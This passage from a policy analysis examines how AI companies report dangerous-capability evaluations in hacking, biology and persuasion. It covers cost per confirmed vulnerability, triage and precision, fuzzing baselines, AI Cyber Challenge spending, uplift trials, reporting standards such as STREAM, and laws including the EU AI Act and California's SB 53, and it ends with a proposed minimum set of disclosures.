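One of the downgraded flaws was in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running tasks. Mythos Preview rated the flaw critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Source code alone rarely shows who holds such credentials.

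Maintainers may have a motive to play down flaws in their own software, so their ratings aren't a perfect standard either. But the outside firms that Anthropic hired also lowered many ratings. The 89% agreement from April poorly predicted later results, perhaps because the early reports were a small, selected group.

### What a confirmed finding costs

The cost per confirmed finding is:

(cost of all runs + cost of triage) / number of confirmed findings

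A report should give the cost of all runs, including those that found nothing. In Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, a thousand runs cost less than $20,000 in total, and the run that found a 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50. Carlini and colleagues warn that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Someone who wants another flaw of that quality should therefore budget for the whole search, and even $20,000 is a very rough guide. If the runs were independent and equally likely to succeed, one success in a thousand would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 in 180 to 1 in 40,000. At $20 a run, the expected cost of the next such flaw would be between about $3,600 and $790,000.

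The search also produced "several dozen" lesser findings, which lower the average cost per finding. Carlini and colleagues don't say how many of these findings reviewers confirmed. The FFmpeg search cost about $10,000. By April, maintainers had fixed three of the flaws it found, which works out to about $3,300 per fixed flaw. Many others were still awaiting disclosure, so the final cost per flaw could be much lower. A report should therefore give the date of its count.

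### When checking costs more than searching

To get one confirmed finding, people have to check 1 / precision reports on average. At 50% precision they check two, and at 1% they check a hundred. The formula can therefore be written as:

cost per confirmed finding = run cost / confirmed findings + cost of checking one report / precision

If reviewers confirmed 40 findings from a $20,000 search, the search would cost $500 per confirmed finding. If each report took eight hours to check at $60 an hour, the rate Lin and colleagues used for a professional, checking would add $480 per report. The checking cost per confirmed finding would therefore depend on precision, the share of reports that reviewers confirmed.

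| Precision | Reports to check | Search cost per confirmed finding | Triage cost per confirmed finding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 42 | $500 | $505 | $1,005 |
| 50% | 80 | $500 | $960 | $1,460 |
| 15% | 267 | $500 | $3,200 | $3,700 |
| 1% | 4,000 | $500 | $48,000 | $48,500 |

Halving the price of running the model would cut the total cost by a quarter in the first row and by about 0.5% in the last. An evaluator who reports only the price of the runs leaves out at least half the total cost.

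The eight hours are an assumption, but Zhang, Park and colleagues report a real case with the same pattern. They gave the coding agent Claude Code 63 known flaws to repair. Running the model cost $119.53, and checking its patches took one person-week, which would cost about $2,400 at $60 an hour. The checking was necessary because 20 of the 53 patches that passed every automatic test were wrong.

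Triage also limits Anthropic, which describes human validation as its bottleneck in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli (2026) expects that, in general, unproven candidates will become easy to produce and the scarce resource will be the time of the people who review and fix them.

False reports from language models may also take longer to dismiss than a static analyser's warnings, because they read like the work of a careful researcher. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (Ding, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-2025 only about 5% of the reports to curl's reward programme were valid, and about 20% were low-quality AI text. At that rate, curl's volunteers had to read about 20 reports to find one real flaw. Curl ended the programme in January 2026.

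### Do false alarms matter to an attacker?

An attacker may care much less about precision than a maintainer does, so a model with 15% precision could be a nuisance to maintainers and still be dangerous. A criminal can have the model attack a test copy of the software and ignore every report that doesn't lead to a working break-in, so false alarms waste only computing time. The criminal also needs just one usable flaw, whereas a maintainer has to deal with all of them.

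This weakens the argument that a high rate of false alarms would make Mythos Preview harmless, but error rates still matter. Automatic testing works well only when success is easy to detect and the attacker can set up a realistic copy of the target. Both conditions may fail for a flaw in a bank's private system. A novice who can't tell a real flaw from an invented one also depends on the model being right.

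Evaluators could report one cost for attackers and another for defenders. The first is the cost of a working exploit, including all failed attempts, which is closer to what an attacker pays. The second is the cost of producing what a defender needs, which is a confirmed flaw with a severity rating and a usable report.

### What the same money buys in fuzzing

Fleischer and colleagues used a rate of five cents per processor-hour. At that rate, the $20,000 spent on OpenBSD would buy 400,000 processor-hours of fuzzing, or about 46 processors running for a year. The same money could instead pay a professional for about 333 hours. Nobody has reported what either would have found in the same code. The fuzzer might well have missed the oldest flaw, but it could have found some of the several dozen others.

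A later test on programs from the AI Cyber Challenge gives a better idea of how much fuzzing finds and what it costs. The challenge's final round had 63 planted flaws in open-source projects. Zhang, Park and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs for 8,906 processor-hours and found 34 of them. At five cents per processor-hour, that would cost about $445, or $13 per flaw found.

The $13 figure understates the cost of a real search, because the researchers ran the fuzzer only on harnesses they knew led to a flaw. Running it for the maximum time on every harness in every challenge would have cost very roughly $11,000, or about $330 per flaw. Triage would add to that, though a crash oracle keeps false alarms few.

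### The cost figures from the AI Cyber Challenge

Seven teams entered AI systems in the final round of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, each with up to $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (DARPA, 2025) reports that together they found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per competition task and contrasted this with the rewards companies pay for reported bugs, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars.

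In Carney's slides in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, the $152 is the cost per success of any kind, not the cost of finding a flaw. A success could be proving a flaw, patching it, judging a static analyser's report or grouping related results.

Carney also gives the total spending, $359,000, of which $82,000 went on language models. At $152 per success, the total would mean about 2,360 successes. Without repeats, the seven teams could have had at most about 1,400 successes on the planted flaws and the static analyser's reports, or about 200 each. Either DARPA counted repeats, which is possible because one team submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, or the $152 covers only the language models. The second explanation gives a more plausible number of successes, about 540, but it would mean that the $152 leaves out more than three-quarters of the spending.

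Zhang, Park and colleagues count 25 real, previously unknown flaws that the teams found in addition to the 54 planted ones. Dividing the $359,000 the teams spent by these 79 flaws gives about $4,500 per separate flaw. This is probably too high for a single system, because several teams often paid to find the same flaw, and the money also paid for patches. The figure excludes the two years of work that went into building the systems.

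How much AI adds to a fuzzer is a more useful figure for an evaluation with a baseline. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 planted flaws that the ordinary fuzzer had missed. The average team spent about $51,000, which suggests very roughly $3,200 to $7,300 per extra flaw, including the cost of patching. The fuzzer was far cheaper for the flaws it could find, but more fuzzing might never have found the others.

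The share of correct submissions ranged from 43% to 95% across teams. The scoring rules reduced a team's points for a challenge by only 6% if half its submissions were wrong, but the penalties still moved Theori from second place to third. Errors can be much more expensive in ordinary triage. In the table above, the total cost per confirmed finding was 45% higher at 50% precision than at 95%.

### The equivalents in biology and persuasion

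Biology and persuasion studies don't produce lists of findings that people can confirm one by one, but they can report similar quantities.

| What readers need to know | Hacking | Biology | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the output is right | Precision, by type and severity of flaw | Critical errors per plan | Share of factual claims that are true |
| What people or tools achieve without the model | Flaws a fuzzer finds for the same money | Results of an internet-only control | Opinion change in an active control |
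| What a success costs | Cost per confirmed finding | Hours per completed task | Cost per person persuaded |

Experts have to count the critical errors in a laboratory plan, because no automatic check reveals them the way a crash reveals a software bug. The average number of critical errors per plan is more informative than a rubric score, but readers also need to know how many plans had none.

The share of plans with no critical errors can change much faster than the average number of errors per plan. In Anthropic's protocol trial, biologists averaged 6.6 critical errors with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. If errors occurred independently, about 1 plan in 700 would have none at the first average and about 1 in 70 at the second, so cutting errors by a third would produce about ten times as many error-free plans. At Anthropic's target of 1.8, about 1 plan in 6 would be error-free. These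 numbers are only illustrative because real errors cluster in the work of weaker participants, but a trial could report the actual distribution.

A report on laboratory work should measure effort in hours and, as with the OpenBSD search, include the hours of people who failed. In Hong and colleagues' trial, each participant had up to 156 hours. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, or one completion for about every 3,000 hours available. Five of the 76 with only the internet did so, or one for about every 2,400 hours. The success rates are uncertain, so these figures are too. Reporting them without an interval would suggest that AI made the work slower, which the trial did not establish.

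Biologists should also record how often the model gives wrong advice and how much time people lose by following it, since a mistake that someone notices in a minute matters much less than one that leads to an order for the wrong DNA.

In persuasion studies, an active control removes apparent successes that the model didn't cause, as triage does in hacking evaluations. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, people working alone made so many mistakes that Claude caused only about a third of the wrong answers people gave when it argued for them. A report should give the difference from the control group with its uncertainty interval, and give results for truthful and deceptive persuasion separately, as Liu and colleagues did.

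A model can persuade people with true claims or false ones, and the harm differs, so evaluators should report both the share of claims that are false and the number of false claims per conversation. If 10% of the AI's claims in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were false, the unrestricted version, which made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, would make nearly four false claims in each, and the slowed version, which made about 12, would make about one. Fact-checkers should check the human persuaders' claims in the same way, without knowing who wrote which message.

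The cost per person persuaded should include what the campaign spent on everyone it tried to reach, including people who ignored the invitation. Leaving them out understates the cost in the same way as quoting $50 for the OpenBSD flaw.

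## Which figures should be mandatory?

There is a good case for requiring AI companies to always report how many results they checked, how many were right or how large the effect was, and whether they compared the model with anything other than AI. A company that claims its model outperforms people or tools should also have to report a full comparison with them. No current law appears to require this, and the most detailed reporting standard covers only biology and chemistry benchmarks.

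### What existing standards require

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out that standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and nonprofits. STREAM has 28 criteria for reporting benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks). For full marks, a company that compares its model with people has to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how it recruited and motivated them, the time and resources they had, and the uncertainty in their scores. These details matter because people who are rushed or poorly motivated score badly, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

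Under STREAM, a company can omit the human baseline if it explains why, for example because the comparison would be illegal or too expensive, or because models surpassed the experts long ago. It must then give another reference point, such as the judgement of an expert panel or, for a model that is not among the most advanced, the score of a stronger one. A report can therefore satisfy STREAM without any non-AI baseline. The people in a human baseline may also have used AI, since the company only has to disclose which tools they had. McCaslin and colleagues recognise part of this problem, warning that comparisons with ever stronger models can hide a worrying absolute level of ability.

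STREAM rates only how well a company reports a test, so a clear description of a bad test could get full marks. It also excludes human uplift trials.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets out 33 guidelines for trials in any subject area. Researchers should register their plan in advance, name one main outcome, justify their choice of control group and report the effect with a 95% confidence interval. The control group may use no tool, the usual tools or an alternative tool, so a trial that compared only two AI models could arguably comply.

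The guidelines include a template for stating a result. In that form, the main finding of the 2025 laboratory trial would be roughly that, among novices attempting three core biology tasks over eight weeks, access to AI lowered the completion rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points compared with internet access alone (95% confidence interval from a fall of 9.9 to a rise of 6.9). A bare claim that a model helps novices doesn't fit the template, because it has no comparison group and no confidence interval. The guidelines' developers admit that some teams will find the full set of guidelines demanding, and nobody has yet tested whether following it improves research.

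In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) applied a checklist to 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods were neither rigorous nor well documented enough to measure differences between people and models reliably. The checklist covers only human baselines, so it doesn't help evaluators set up a fuzzer.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, proposed three tiers for reporting biology evaluations in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025). The public tier includes who took part, how well people performed and the study's limitations. Detailed methods for uplift trials would be shared only with trusted experts and governments, and a model's specific vulnerabilities only with those responsible for fixing them.

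*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes a minimum of five disclosures: the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. An evaluator could make all five without comparing the model with any baseline.

STREAM has no obvious counterpart for hacking. McCaslin and colleagues think extending it would be fairly straightforward, but a hacking version would need extra criteria for searches for unknown flaws, because these lack a benchmark's answer key and evaluators have to pay people to check the findings. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) covers thresholds and likely attacks but is not a reporting standard. For persuasion, the 33 general guidelines are the closest substitute.

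### How three company reports scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), who all worked on STREAM, applied it to the company reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* All three reports came out in spring 2025, before STREAM existed.

The best-documented tests at least partly met only about half the criteria that applied to them. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. When Reed and colleagues combined the best example of each criterion from all the reports, the companies together had at least partly met 16 of 23 and fully met 8. No company even partly met the other seven. None gave an example question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's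 abilities, or the results that would have changed its conclusion.

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all used versions of the same virology test. Only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, but it left out the expert score that the other two reported. Each company could have added its missing figure with almost no extra work.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it was somewhat better than its predecessors, but not whether that was cause for concern. Reed and colleagues then added published expert scores for the six tests. Gemini beat the experts on three and was plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. At least one of these comparisons favours the model, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test.

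The choice of test version can also hide progress between models. OpenAI used a version of the virology test with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%. On the version the test's developers recommend, where a model must identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

Three reports from 2025 are a small and dated sample, and Reed and colleagues have the impression that reporting has since become more detailed. But Anthropic's 2026 report on Mythos Preview still left the internet-only group's error count out of its text.

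### What the law requires

The main rules for advanced AI models require companies to assess severe risks and disclose something about the results, but none appears to require a non-AI baseline. The rules let companies choose the comparison.

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies can comply by following a voluntary code or in some other suitable way, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. That code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), lists human uplift studies, benchmarks and red teaming among the possible methods of evaluation.

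Companies that sign the code must use the best available methods to bring out a model's full abilities, and must match what a likely attacker could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). These requirements cover only the model's side of the comparison. A company that gave its model the best tools but compared it with unprepared people would overstate the uplift.

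California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires developers to publish a report on each new model. Large developers must include their assessments of catastrophic risk. Under the EU's AI Act, similar disclosures go directly to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first American law on the safety of the most advanced models. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

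*California SB 53* (2025) excludes from its definition of catastrophic risk any information that people could get in substantially similar form from a source other than an AI model. A company that relied on this exception would need to know what people can find without AI, but the exception doesn't require it to run a test.

Under the law, large developers must publish how they approach national and international standards and industry best practice, according to CalMatters' *SB 53*. If a widely accepted standard included a non-AI baseline, these companies would have to explain how they approach it, even without a new law.

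Other rules don't require a baseline either. New York's RAISE Act requires reasonable safety protocols and forbids releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The US government's tests of AI models' hacking ability are voluntary, according to The Next Web's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. A company can still choose to include a baseline. METR's *Safety Security Framework*, a sample document for developers, bases its hacking threshold on the cost of an attack with AI compared with the cost of hiring human professionals.

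### The case against mandatory figures

One objection is that publication could help attackers. Publishing the details of unpatched flaws is a serious risk, and a biology report that showed exactly where novices get stuck could guide someone who wanted to cause harm. Even a summary can be dangerous if it confirms a new threat.

Most summary figures carry much less risk. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would have to publish them, puts human performance in its public tier because readers need it to interpret the results and publishing it probably wouldn't increase the danger. STREAM allows a company to show sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. When SecureBio, which tests models before release, removes something from a public report, it states whether the removal materially affects the conclusions. It also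 doesn't let AI developers remove results just because they are unfavourable.

Human trials are also too slow and expensive to repeat for every release, but much of the missing information would cost almost nothing to report, because the researchers must already have known how many people took part and what the results were. Vaccaro and colleagues listed nine public evaluations of whether language models help people with harmful tasks. They found no sample size for four of them. Four reported that the difference was not significant but gave no figure, and only one shared its data.

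Models may change before a trial ends. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting uplift from a new model's scores and using human trials only for spot checks. Nine evaluations, with different tasks and several missing results, are far too few for reliable predictions. Mandatory reporting would help, because even a trial of an outdated model could improve predictions for the next model.

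The most important objection is that companies might wait for proof of uplift before taking precautions, and a badly written rule could have that effect. For new claims about what AI causes, the 33 guidelines recommend a significance threshold of 0.005, a tenth of the usual 0.05. With a two-sided test at that threshold, a trial would need about 680 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the 2025 laboratory trial's completion rate. That is nearly twice as many people as it would need with the test used in the 2025 trial.

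A strict significance threshold makes much more sense when a company wants to advertise its model's benefits than when it is looking for danger. Vaccaro and colleagues would keep the threshold at 0.05, aim for at least 95% power and be lenient about corrections for testing several outcomes. To support a claim of safety, they would require evidence that any effect is too small to matter.

A reporting rule should require the estimated effect and its uncertainty interval, but not statistical significance. A company could still restrict a model on weak evidence, state that it had not yet run a baseline, and finish the comparison later. It should need stronger evidence to claim that a model is safe. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some experts also want companies to be more open when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

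### A proposed minimum

The minimum set of figures below is a proposal that no regulator or standards body has adopted. It is based on the omissions that made the evaluations in hacking, biology and persuasion hardest to interpret. It would apply to any test that a company uses to support a public claim or a release decision.

| Figure | Hacking | Biology | Persuasion | When and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
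| Baseline and its date, or a statement that there was none | Fuzzer and static analyser, or professionals for multi-step attacks | Similar people with only the internet | Human persuaders or an ordinary campaign | Always, in public |
| Budget for the model | Computing, money and staff time | Hours, training and software | Time, message length and instructions | Always, in public |
| Sample checked | Findings reviewed, out of how many, and how reviewers chose them | People who started and people who dropped out | People contacted and people who took part | Always, in public |
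| Model's result, with a 95% interval | Precision for each type of flaw, or share of attacks completed | Success rate or critical errors per plan | Change compared with an active control | Always, in public |
| Baseline's budget and result | Same measures on the same targets | Same measures on the same task | Same measures on the same topics | In public, with any claim of superiority or if the company already has them |
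| Full cost | Runs and triage per confirmed finding | Hours per completed task, including failures | Cost per person persuaded, including recruitment | In confidence, or in public if the company claims that the model is cheaper |
| Underlying records | Reports of unpatched flaws | Protocols and results for each step | Messages and targeting methods | In confidence, to a regulator or auditor |

The first four rows are always mandatory because a reader can't interpret any result without them, and a company that has run a test should already have most of this information. The main exception is precision, which requires people to check a random sample of findings. At eight hours per finding and $60 an hour, checking 200 findings would cost $96,000, while checking 50 would cost $24,000. If three-quarters of the findings were real, the smaller sample would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage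 points, which is still small enough to tell a model that is usually right from one that is usually wrong.

"Superiority" has to include claims that a model is faster or cheaper than existing tools, or can do things they can't. The same requirement should apply to a claim that a model adds nothing to those tools. Otherwise, a company could declare that a model was below a threshold such as Amazon's, which refers to publicly available tools, without testing any of those tools.

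Deadlines for publishing comparisons should reflect their cost, which differs greatly between domains. In hacking, a fuzzer test is cheap, so a rule could reasonably require a company to publish the result within a few months of its claim. In biology, several companies could share one large trial, with a single internet-only group and a separate group for each model. Each company would pay less, and readers could compare the models directly.

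Under these rules, Anthropic could still have restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. But it would have had to state that it had not run a fuzzer for comparison, and to report the precision of a random sample of all its findings. Its researchers' claim that language models differ qualitatively from earlier methods would also have set a deadline for running a fuzzer test. Khlaaf would have got the comparison she asked for, though not a strict false-positive rate.

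A company could still fill in every row using a weak baseline, such as an outdated fuzzer or novices with no reason to try hard. An auditor who checks only the finished figures would struggle to notice this, so someone independent should approve the baseline before the test begins. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), the European code already requires signatories to bring in outside evaluators unless the model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed or they can't find any evaluators after reasonable efforts. These evaluators work under confidentiality rules, so they could also check the costs and unpatched flaws that a company doesn't publish.
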